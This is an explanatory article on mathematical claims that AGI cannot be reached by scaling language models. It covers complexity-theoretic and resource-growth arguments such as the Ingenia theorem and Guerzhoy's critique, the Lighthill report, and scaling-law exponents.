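# Mathematical impossibility claims about reaching AGI by scaling language models

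## What a resource-growth argument claims

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers run text through the network, compare its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network, often many billions) to improve the predictions. The loss is the average penalty for those predictions, so lower is better. Because text is partly unpredictable, some loss always remains, which researchers call the irreducible loss. Developers often train the model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

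Training language models with more parameters, text and compute has so far lowered their loss, and models with a lower loss have generally been able to do more. People disagree about whether this leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Some sceptics argue on quantitative grounds that the computation, data or energy needed to reach AGI grows faster than anyone could supply it.

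### Target, method class, demand and budget

A resource-growth argument has four parts, whether or not its author lays them out. The target is what supposedly cannot be achieved, here AGI under some definition. The method class is the set of ways to build a system that the claim covers, which may range from one network design to all learning from data. The demand function gives how much of a resource a method needs for a given task size or level of performance. The feasible budget is the most of that resource the world could supply by a given date. If D(m, T) is the amount method m needs to reach target T, and B is the budget, the conclusion is that D(m, T) > B for every m in the class.

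A resource-growth argument for impossibility makes a claim about every method in a class, so it needs a lower bound on the resources any of them would use. Measurements of today's models show what one method uses, which gives only an upper bound on what the most efficient method needs. A lower bound can come from a proof about the whole class, or from the assumption that no method in it will do much better than the ones already measured.

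In a 1972 letter, the logician Kurt Gödel sketched a resource-growth argument about biology. He guessed that mathematicians would one day disprove the mechanistic account of life by showing that the laws of physics, starting from randomly scattered particles, had almost no chance of forming a human body within geological time. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, sees no reason to prefer Gödel's guess to modern biology, but he admires the phrasing. Gödel named a target, a mechanism and a time limit, and he knew the claim would be false without that limit. He did not give a demand function, and Aaronson thinks complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, is hopelessly far from supplying one.

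A resource-growth argument needs to define AGI as carefully as its other terms. Rapaport (2022) begins his defence of AI in *Will AI Succeed?* by noting that the answer depends on what "AI" and "succeed" mean. A proof that no system can be right on every possible input does not by itself rule out a system that is right about as often as a person.

### Uncomputable, intractable, unaffordable

"Impossible" can mean three quite different things in this literature, and they call for different evidence.

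A problem is uncomputable if no finite amount of time and memory is enough to solve it in general. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem. No program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Diagonal proofs, which derive a contradiction by applying a supposed solver to itself, try to show this kind of impossibility, so they don't depend on how much time or memory is available. Rapaport's thesis is only about this kind of impossibility, and he treats physical limits separately. He holds that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is uncomputable, and that no such argument has been generally accepted.

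A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle but the resources needed to solve it grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. The AI-by-Learning theorem is the claim that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable in this sense.

"Unaffordable" is the weakest of the three words and probably the most relevant in practice. The resources needed may grow only polynomially, or follow a power law, and still be too expensive. If the compute required grows as the twentieth power of performance, it counts as efficient by the textbook definition, yet doubling performance takes about a million times as much compute. The argument from scaling laws, the measured curves that relate loss to compute, is a claim of this kind. Such claims depend on prices, chips and algorithms, so they can stop being true within a few years.

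Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, distinguish the uncomputable from the intractable in much the same way. They classify undecidability results under "deduction" and reserve "intractability" for physical limits on memory and computing power. They list "unlearnability" under both headings, as a deductive result in some papers and as an intractability result in another. They also found that certain theorems are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

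### How fast things grow

Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of cities on a delivery route or the number of digits in a number to be factored. Polynomial growth means the work rises like n, n², n³ or another fixed power of n. Exponential growth means the work rises like 2ⁿ, so adding one to n doubles the work. Aaronson illustrates the difference by comparing writing down a thousand-digit number with counting up to it. The table is based on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the first exascale supercomputers.

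| n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a millionth of a billionth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁷⁵ years |

Faster hardware helps much more when the work grows polynomially than when it grows exponentially. If the work grows as n³, a machine a thousand times faster can handle problems ten times as large. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the same machine adds only about ten to n, and computing power that doubles every year raises n by one a year. A proof of exponential demand is therefore attractive to someone arguing for impossibility, because they hardly need to know how much computing power is available.

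People usually treat "polynomial" as meaning "practical", but this is a rule of thumb, and Aaronson gives counterexamples. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, but it needs only about 22,000 steps at n = 1,000,000,000. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless from n = 2 onwards. Some growth rates, such as n raised to the power log n, fall between polynomial and exponential. The rule mostly works because algorithms this odd rarely turn up, though Aaronson considers it an open question why they are rare.

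Proofs of intractability usually rely on a class of problems called NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding them is hard. For example, a filled-in Sudoku grid is easy to check. P contains the problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, a mathematician shows how to translate any instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one in polynomial time. A fast method for the new problem would then yield a fast method for the known one, and therefore for every problem in NP.

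Intractability results of this type depend on the assumption that P and NP differ. Nobody has proved this, but nearly all complexity theorists assume it, and Aaronson thinks they are reasonable to do so. The assumption is about as safe as an unproved conjecture can be. Whether the results apply to real systems is usually more doubtful.

### Worst cases and constants

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no fast method is right on every instance of an NP-hard problem, but one could still be right on nearly all the instances that anyone meets. Aaronson lists this limitation among the common criticisms of complexity theory and replies that researchers now also study average-case hardness, and that modern cryptography depends on problems that are hard on typical instances too. But an average requires a probability distribution over instances, and he concedes that it is hard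 to say what "the instances that arise in practice" are. For human language and behaviour, the difficulty seems to be specifying that distribution.

Aaronson stresses that the problems complexity theorists call intractable are, as far as anyone can tell, at least as hard for humans as for computers. People cannot factor enormous numbers either, for example. If someone proves that a task is NP-hard and people nevertheless perform it, they are presumably not solving the general problem. They may handle only its easier instances or settle for approximate answers. The right program may also be hard to find but efficient to run, a possibility Aaronson credits to the mathematician Gil Kalai. An efficient program that converses like a person might exist, but finding it might take exponential resources.

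Growth rates also ignore constants. Computer scientists treat 5n² and 10³⁰n² as the same rate, although the second would be impractical even at n = 1. Claims about growth rates are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as n goes to infinity, so strictly speaking they imply nothing about a particular size such as n = 10,000.

AGI may not have an n. Aaronson raises this problem for the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. He doubts that it makes sense to extend the test to conversations of unlimited length, because human conversational capacity is finite. "Matches people across most cognitive tasks" also seems to be a target of fixed size. A theorem about growth applies to that target only after someone has specified what grows and how large it is when the target is reached.

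Aaronson still does not think complexity arguments can be dismissed. If an asymptotic result suggests a difficulty, someone who expects none should say whether they think the underlying conjecture is false, the relevant instances are easy, or the constants are small, all of which are claims that can be checked.

### A table larger than the universe

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. A program that answers by looking up a stored reply needs one entry for each prompt. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to hold about a hundred trillion entries. Each further token of prompt multiplies the size of the table by another 50,000. This resource-growth argument is sound, and it shows that no future budget could make the lookup table feasible.

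Yet a language model with ten billion parameters can reply to any of these prompts, and its file fits on a memory stick. If the model always outputs its most likely next token, it gives one fixed reply to each of the 10⁹⁴ prompts, as the table would. The lower bound is correct for tables but doesn't apply to programs that compute their replies.

Not every table can be produced by a short program. There are far more possible tables than short programs, so a table filled in at random would almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself. Compression works when the replies have structure. Much of the debate about AGI concerns how much structure human cognition has and whether a given method can find it with reasonable resources.

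Aaronson uses a lookup table to make a different point, against the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computer could do what human mathematicians do. Aaronson allows a generous 10²⁰ bits for a conversation and imagines a table that lists the right next remark for every possible history of that length. The table would not fit inside the observed universe, but it is finite, so a program that passes the Turing test exists, and computability theory can't rule one out. Anyone who thinks passing is impossible has to argue from the resources a program would need. They could conjecture that no program does essentially better than the table, so that the resources needed to pass grow exponentially with the length of the test. Aaronson grants that this isn't trivially false, but he sees no compelling evidence for it and little hope of a proof, since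 complexity theorists have not yet been able to separate P from NP.

Proofs about a restricted class of methods are much easier to find, but they may settle little, as one of Aaronson's examples shows. People see at once that n + 1 pigeons cannot be put into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. As of 2011, a standard solver given this statement as a logical formula for n = 1,000 would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Mathematicians have proved that large classes of algorithms must behave like this on the pigeonhole formula, even though counting the pigeons and holes solves the problem easily.

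### The Lighthill report

An argument of this form had consequences for AI long before language models. In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field to help it decide on a growing number of grant applications. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he singled out researchers' failure to recognise the "combinatorial explosion" as one general cause of twenty-five years of disappointment. He meant that the number of ways to group the elements of a knowledge base grows extremely fast as the base gets larger. If a program has 30 options at each of 10 steps, there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ paths to search.

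He found the combinatorial explosion nearly everywhere. In automatic theorem proving, it had quickly cancelled out the gains from faster computers. In speech recognition, it confined learning programs to tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. He admired Terry Winograd's program, which could converse about coloured blocks on a table top, but wrote that any extension to a much wider subject matter would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion". He reported a widely held view that highly general systems able to learn over a large knowledge base were unrealistic in the 20th century, and declined to speculate beyond 2000. The report caused a severe loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

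Lighthill was largely right about the search methods of his day. Blind search fails, and the programs that worked in 1972 relied heavily on knowledge that people had put in by hand. His opponents barely contested this. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, answered that the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" was its word for a device that reduces it. He admitted that some colleagues had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics in theorem proving. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, in a reply printed with Lighthill's report, added that nobody could guarantee that better heuristics would be found or prove that finding them was impossible.

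Lighthill had no estimate of how resource needs would grow for methods that find their own heuristics. Chess later provided an example. He had used the game as a test case, noting that the best programs played like good county club players and that people in the field did not then consider learning programs applicable to it. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with fast search and an evaluation function still designed largely by people. Twenty years later AlphaZero, given only the rules, reached a higher level by learning from games against itself. It still searched, but it looked at far fewer positions than conventional programs because a trained network selected which moves to examine.

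## The theorem that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable

Lighthill could not say how the computation needed by programs that learn their own heuristics would grow. Van Rooij, Guest and four colleagues in cognitive science and computer science claim to have an answer, which they call the Ingenia Theorem. They claim it proves that creating human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the peer-reviewed journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2024.

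The authors accept that human cognition is a form of computation, so they are not arguing that any part of it is uncomputable. They object to the inference that because a program for it exists, engineers will soon find it. By AGI they mean a system as domain-general as a person, able to apply any belief to any new problem. Their argument covers every machine-learning method, present or future.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

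The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and wants to build a human-like AI from data on human behaviour. Ingenia can use any learning method at no cost. The data contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias, whereas real developers mostly use material scraped from the internet without its context.

The data are pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Ingenia draws these pairs from a probability distribution D, which captures how people behave. The authors encode each situation as a string of n bits and each behaviour as a string of m bits, so n measures how complex the situations are. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that a person might show in situation s. The authors define the AI-by-Learning problem as follows.

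*Given:* an integer K and a way of sampling from D.

*Task:* find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n) over the randomness in the sampling, satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn from D.

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score of a random guess. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be any non-negligible functions. A function f is non-negligible if, for some fixed d, f(n) ≥ 1/nᵈ for all sufficiently large n, so both may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than polynomially.

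This requirement is very weak. Suppose each behaviour is ten bits long, so 1,024 are possible, and a person might show any of 32 in a given situation. A random guess would then be right about 3.1% of the time. If n is 1,000 and both margins are 1/n, Ingenia needs an algorithm that is right about 3.2% of the time, and has to find one in only 1 of every 1,000 attempts.

K represents the memory available for storing the program. Ingenia can increase K by buying more memory, and the paper says that anyone who expects machine learning to produce AGI is assuming that the method keeps working as K grows. The paper requires the programming language to be able to express at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines, which rules out trivially weak systems. It also allows the assumption that every candidate program runs in polynomial time. Under that assumption, any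 difficulty lies in finding the program, a possibility Aaronson credits to Kalai.

### Perfect programs and coin tosses

To show that AI-by-Learning is hard, van Rooij and colleagues start from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies a way to sample from a distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It also supplies an integer k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

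1. There is an efficient program M of size at most k such that Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
2. For every program M of size at most k, Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The question is whether some short program predicts y perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, even with unlimited running time. For example, with n = 10,000 and δ = 1/2, the best short program in the second case beats a coin by less than one part in 10³⁰.

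The two cases would be easy to tell apart given the perfect program. Without it, there are only examples, and finding a program that fits them may mean searching an enormous space. The complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that this kind of problem is NP-hard. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* acknowledges that Perfect-vs-Chance is somewhat unnatural and has no special connection to human cognition.

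They then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Assume that some learning method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K = k, and let the learner sample from the instance's distribution. With two possible behaviours and one right answer, chance is 1/2.
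3. The learner returns an algorithm A. Draw fresh samples and count how often A is right.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the most accurate algorithm.
5. If that algorithm beats 1/2 by a non-negligible margin, answer "case 1". Otherwise answer "case 2".

In case 2, no program of size at most k noticeably beats chance, so the learner cannot have returned one that does. In case 1, a good program exists, and by assumption at least a fraction δ(n) of the learner's runs return a program that beats chance. Testing on fresh samples detects programs that have merely memorised their training data.

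The repetition takes a lot of computation, but the amount grows only as a polynomial in n. Suppose n is 10,000 and both margins are 1/n, so that one run in 10,000 yields an algorithm that is right 50.01% of the time. Running the learner 50,000 times and testing each result on 2.5 billion fresh samples gives the wrong answer less than one time in fifty. The assumed learner would therefore give a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem, and with it every problem in NP.

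### What the proof depends on

The procedure above uses random samples and occasionally errs, so it gives a fast *randomised* algorithm. The problems that such algorithms can solve form the class BPP. To reach a contradiction, the proof must assume that BPP does not contain all of NP. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, because a fast randomised method might conceivably exist where no fast deterministic one does. Few complexity theorists expect that, and the assumption is the least doubtful part of the argument.

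A proof separating algebraic complexity classes would not settle whether all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms. The best-known pair, VP and VNP, are analogues of P and NP that concern how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial. Complexity theorists know of no way to use VP ≠ VNP to show that some NP problems lack fast randomised algorithms.

The reduction depends on the size limit, because the promise in case 2 covers only programs of length at most k. If Ingenia could return a much longer program, a score above 50% would no longer show that case 1 holds. So the theorem is about the difficulty of finding a short program that works, though developers usually don't mind if their network is far larger than the shortest program for the job. Hirahara and Nanashima show in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that NP is hard on average exactly when the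 length of the shortest good program is hard to approximate on average, within a factor they specify. Learning theorists have hardness results without a length limit, but those rest on cryptographic assumptions, which are stronger than the one used here.

The theorem also concerns computing time rather than data. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) programs of length at most K, so a learner with unlimited time could test them all on the same examples. The number of examples it needed to beat chance by a fixed margin would be roughly proportional to K. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to human-level complexity will consume astronomical amounts of time and samples, but only the claim about time follows from their proof.

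### Two meanings of D

Step 2 of the reduction takes a learner that works on human behaviour and gives it samples from an artificial distribution, on which nothing guarantees that it will work. This is the central objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* by Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto.

In the main text, D is the distribution of situations and human behaviours. In the appendix, which contains the full proof, the learner has to succeed "regardless of the distribution D". The only restriction on D there is that a program can sample from it in polynomial time, which Guerzhoy calls "polytime-sampleable". He argues that the proof can go through if D is arbitrary, but that the name AI-by-Learning is then wrong, because the problem is learning any tractable function from examples. The name does fit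 if D is human behaviour, he argues, but the authors haven't shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to that problem.

Encryption illustrates why we can't expect a learner to handle every distribution. Let x be a message and y one bit of its encrypted form under a secret key. The encryption program with the key inside it is short and fast, and it predicts y perfectly. If the cipher is secure, nobody without the key can predict y better than chance in a reasonable time, however many examples they see, so a learner that handled every distribution would break the cipher. Guerzhoy gives cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input in a way that is hard to reverse, as an example of a source that is easy to sample but impossible to learn. Nobody has shown that such sources arise naturally in human behaviour.

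Human behaviour also has a lot of structure that a hash function lacks. For example, situations that are photographs share the statistical regularities of natural images, and behaviours that are chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess. Requiring that a program can sample D quickly barely restricts D, since it still allows distributions in which people habitually utter strings that no real person would produce.

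Guerzhoy compares the argument to a mistake about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard. Yet if every clause of the formula contains only two variables, as in "(x or not y) and (y or z)", the problem is called 2-SAT and a computer can solve it quickly. Someone who calls a particular formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete still has to show that it is one of the hard ones. Similarly, proving that the learning problem is hard over all distributions does not settle whether it is hard for the human one.

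For an arbitrary D, though, the theorem does show that unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, no fast learning method can take samples from every possible source and return a short program that beats chance whenever a good one exists. That rules out the idea that a general enough learner with enough data will quickly find whatever pattern is there. This is not a new discovery. Guerzhoy traces the general fact that some tractable functions are not learnable to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper *A Theory of the Learnable*, which founded the field that studies such questions.

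Computational learning theory has long treated the distribution that examples come from as part of the problem. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys which functions efficient algorithms can learn, both in Valiant's original setting, where the learner must handle any distribution of inputs, and in variants that fix the distribution in advance. Efficient algorithms exist for important classes of functions in both settings. A hardness result therefore needs to specify which functions and distributions it covers, and the Ingenia Theorem covers far more than human behaviour.

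### Putting ImageNet in place of AGI

Guerzhoy also tests the proof by replacing "AGI" throughout the paper with "image recognition in ImageNet". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, so the situations become photographs and the behaviours become labels, while the mathematics stays the same. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks have done this well since 2012.

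He sees three possible explanations. The formalisation may not capture what people mean by an intractable task, the proof may be flawed, or engineers may have done something intractable. The last is a remote possibility for ImageNet. To rule it out, he offers an easier task, sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner can certainly do that, and the substitution works just as well with it.

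The proof doesn't seem to rely on a distinction between narrow tasks like ImageNet and human cognition, though the authors might appeal to one in reply. They hold that the theorem covers domain-general capacities, which can operate on an unbounded range of situations, unlike cases such as chess, with its fixed board and rules. But the reduction represents situations as bit strings and behaviour as a single bit. Generality enters the formal set-up only through the requirement that the programming language can express at least neural networks, circuits or finite-state machines, and image classifiers meet that requirement too.

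The same gap weakens van Rooij and colleagues' claim about building cognition in pieces. They extend the theorem to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, and add that engineers cannot avoid it by modelling these one at a time. If someone could quickly model every capacity and quickly join the models together, they would have a fast method for the whole, which would contradict the theorem. This reasoning is valid, but it relies on the theorem holding for the whole, and the theorem has so far not been shown to hold for the human D.

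### No free lunch

A second, simpler impossibility result in learning theory, the no-free-lunch theorem, is that every learner does badly on some task. The proof, as outlined in course notes from the University of British Columbia, starts with 2m possible inputs, each labelled by a fair coin toss. A learner that sees m examples has seen the labels of at most half the inputs. It can only guess the rest, and half of those guesses will be wrong on average, so its expected error over all the inputs is at least 1/4. That is an average over every possible labelling, so at least one labelling must give an error of at least 1/4.

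This result holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power, because the examples do not contain the missing labels. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the examples may contain enough information to identify a good program, but the difficulty is the time needed to find it. Both results quantify over all possible tasks, however, and neither shows that human behaviour is among the tasks where learning fails.

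In practice, a learner escapes the no-free-lunch theorem through its inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make it find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were convolutional, which means they apply the same small pattern detectors all over an image. Once such a network learns to detect an edge in one corner, it can detect it anywhere. This helps with photographs but would be useless for predicting encrypted bits. Guerzhoy argues that a proof about AGI would probably have to address the possibility that some learner has a bias well suited to human behaviour, even if a blind search would take forever. He grants that people may never find such a bias, but he knows of no proof that finding one is mathematically impossible.

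In the extreme case, a learner's bias supplies the whole answer. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some algorithm generates human behaviour. A "learner" that ignored its data and printed that algorithm would solve AI-by-Learning for the human D almost instantly, given enough memory to hold the algorithm. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but it exists mathematically, so the problem for one fixed D cannot be intractable. Complexity theory applies to families of problems. A theorem about human behaviour would therefore have to restrict the learners, say to one kind of network and training method, or let D range over many possible human-like distributions and explain why those are the relevant ones.

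Children may be the most familiar case of a learner with a suitable bias. They learn to behave like people after a few years of exposure to other people. Their brains became good at this through evolution, which took an amount of time and trial and error that is very hard to estimate. Whether engineers can find an adequate substitute is an open empirical question.

A 2024 report on the Dutch-studies site Neerlandistiek about a talk by van Rooij states the result more carefully than the paper's abstract does. According to the report, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". An inductive bias is such an assumption, and every learning method that engineers use has one.

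### The case for leaving D unrestricted

The paper does have a case for a very general D. If cognition is computation, it follows only that some computational process generates human behaviour, and assuming more would require a further argument. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and its first author imply that limiting D to distributions a program can sample in polynomial time is already a significant restriction.

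They also credit human cognition with two properties that make it look almost unlimited. It is productive, meaning that people can in principle form infinitely many distinct thoughts and sentences, and a person with pen and paper can in principle compute any computable function. The authors use these properties to justify a rich class of candidate programs, but one could also use them to defend a general D. If people can carry out any algorithm, then records of their behaviour could include the inputs and outputs of algorithms that no learner can infer.

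Guerzhoy raises several difficulties with this repair. It isn't obvious that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. They would need paper, and then it matters whether the data include what they wrote on it. Learning may become much easier if the data include these intermediate steps, and the task may stop being a natural one if they don't. For instance, a one-time pad is a cipher whose secret random key is as long as the message. If the data omit the key, neither a person nor an AI could learn to predict what someone using the cipher will write, so the impossibility isn't specific to AI.

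People may also execute only algorithms that are already known or close to known ones. If the training data contain Python code for every such algorithm, the learning problem is very likely tractable. He acknowledges that nobody has code for human-like behaviour in general or has shown that it can be written. But the human activities that are clearly complex enough to be irreversible, such as working through a cipher by hand, probably correspond to existing programs.

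A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough for mathematics to apply to it. If it relied on some unlearnable part of human behaviour, it would also have to show that this part is interesting in itself, since anyone can make learning impossible by choosing data for that purpose. Guerzhoy thinks it is conceptually possible to try to reduce a known hard problem to one about real human behaviour, but he does not claim that the attempt would succeed. He says a proof that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary in the relevant sense would be highly interesting.

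Defining the distribution is probably the harder of the two tasks. A precise mathematical description of how people behave in every situation would be close to a complete theory of psychology, and anyone who had one might be able to build the system the theorem is supposed to rule out.

### Whether the idealisations make the result conservative

Van Rooij and colleagues present their theorem as a lower bound on the real difficulty of making human-like AI from human data. Ingenia has perfect data, can use any method, needs to perform only slightly better than chance, and is guaranteed that a suitable algorithm exists. Real engineers have none of these advantages. They argue that if the task is intractable for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for everyone else.

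If a simplified task is intractable, the real task is too, provided that every simplification makes the task easier. Guerzhoy replies that one change makes it harder. Real engineers need a method that works on human data, while Ingenia needs one that works on data from any sampleable source, including sources designed to resist learning. The proof does not show that the changes that make the task easier outweigh this one, so the result does not bound the difficulty of the real task.

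They also argue against people who call AGI inevitable. Anyone who says that a search is bound to succeed in practice, they write, needs a fast procedure that provably finds the target, and the theorem shows that no such procedure can exist. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But developers who expect to build AGI usually reason from past progress and don't claim to have a proof, and the theorem doesn't address that kind of forecast.

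### The evidence from existing systems

Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion seems odd when existing systems converse fluently. They reason that every existing AI was produced by a procedure that finished in a feasible time, so it cannot have solved an intractable problem. They conclude that these systems must differ substantially from people and fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. They call such systems "decoys" and predict that rigorous tests will reveal the differences. As evidence, they cite studies in which models that seemed human-like on loose tests failed stricter ones, including tests of less common features of language.

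The inference is invalid for a particular D, for the reasons Guerzhoy gives. A fast procedure cannot succeed on every distribution, but it can succeed on some, and we cannot tell from a system's short training time whether its distribution was one of them.

The low standard for success also makes the prediction doubtful. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens, as many as there were prompts in the lookup-table example. Even if 10³⁶ of them were replies a person might give to a remark, a random string would be acceptable only once in 10⁵⁸ tries. A language model that replies sensibly half the time exceeds chance by nearly 50 percentage points, and current models do better than that in ordinary conversation. The theorem is asymptotic, so performance at any one size can't refute it. But the paper also claims that existing systems miss this low standard, and on everyday prompts that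 appears to be false. The stricter tests it cites show that models err in ways people don't, but a model can do that and still perform far above chance.

They also write that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations" however much the systems improve. This may well be true, but it is a weaker criticism than it sounds. If each situation is described by 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible situations, and a system that erred on 1% of them would be wrong in about 10²⁹⁹. The formal definition of AI-by-Learning weights situations by how likely they are under D, so such a system could be almost perfect by that measure if its errors fell on unlikely situations.

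Press coverage went further than the theorem. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that there will never be enough computing power to create AGI with human-level cognition by machine learning, and quoted van Rooij calling it "impossible". This is close to the paper's abstract, which describes a formal proof that creating such systems is intractable. Both the article and the abstract omit the condition that the learner must cope with every sampleable distribution.

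Two of the authors, van Rooij and Guest, have since repeated the claim for psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, which warns against treating AI systems as minds or as theories of the mind. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. Their preprint relies on the 2024 theorem without adding to the proof, and it does not cite Guerzhoy. In the preprint, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way. The version published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* in June 2026 has "cannot realistically" instead, and limits the claim to reliable approximation that is domain-general.

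In a footnote to the preprint, van Rooij and Guest further concede that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", but maintain that the theorem rules out doing so in a domain-general sense. This distinction would account for ImageNet, and it is reasonable to hold on other grounds. But the definition of AI-by-Learning contains no measure of how circumscribed a task is, so the theorem can't be used to determine which tasks qualify, or whether a system trained on a large share of everything people have written falls within the exception.

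## The argument from small scaling exponents

The AI-by-Learning theorem covers every learning method but uses no measurements of existing systems. A second argument starts from measurements of how the loss falls with scale. Each further cut in the loss has required a much larger increase in scale than the one before. Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, and Sauro Succi, a physicist at the Italian Institute of Technology, argue that the improvement is too slow to be sustainable.

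### Power laws for loss

The loss on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and 0.69 if it was one half. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text that was not in the training data.

A power law relates the average loss L to the amount N of some resource:

L = A/Nᵃ

Here A is a constant and a is the scaling exponent. Dividing the loss by k takes k^(1/a) times as much of the resource, so a small exponent means slow progress. Halving the loss takes twice as much if a is 1, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much if a is 0.1.

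Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured these exponents in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed a power law in each resource as long as the others were plentiful, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for training tokens and 0.050 for compute divided well between a larger model and more training. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

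Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%. If the power laws continued to hold, halving the loss would take about 9,100 times as many parameters, 1,500 times as much text or a million times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged the diminishing returns but expected larger models to keep performing better.

### Loss as a numerical error

*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) compares these exponents with those of numerical methods in science. When a physicist solves an equation on a grid of points, the error should shrink as a power of the number of points. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling, have an exponent of 1/2, which scientists already consider slow. The table extends the comparison to language models, for which the paper uses exponents of 0.05 to 0.1.

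| Method | Exponent | Resources to halve the error | Resources to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, typical accuracy | 2 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Monte Carlo | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Language model, optimistic | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| Language model, compute | 0.05 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

Coveney and Succi stress the tenfold cut and apply the exponent of 0.05 to power consumption. The figure of 1,024 comes from a follow-up paper. They reserve the word "wall" for a negative exponent, where extra resources would increase the error, and they accept that language models have not reached one. Despite their title, they consider the debate about a wall comparatively marginal because they think the positive exponents are already too small.

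The paper argues that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for scientific work, and it mentions AGI only in passing. A system could match people across most cognitive tasks and still fall short of that standard, since people also fall short of it. Anyone who uses the argument against AGI therefore has to add a premise about how accurate AGI must be.

Language modeling is also a harder problem than the ones it is compared with. The grid exponent of 2 is for a one-dimensional problem. A grid method's exponent is divided by the number of dimensions, as explained in the follow-up paper, so the same method has an exponent of 0.1 in 20 dimensions. Monte Carlo's exponent doesn't shrink as dimensions are added, but the method typically estimates one average, while a language model has to learn a probability for every token in every context.

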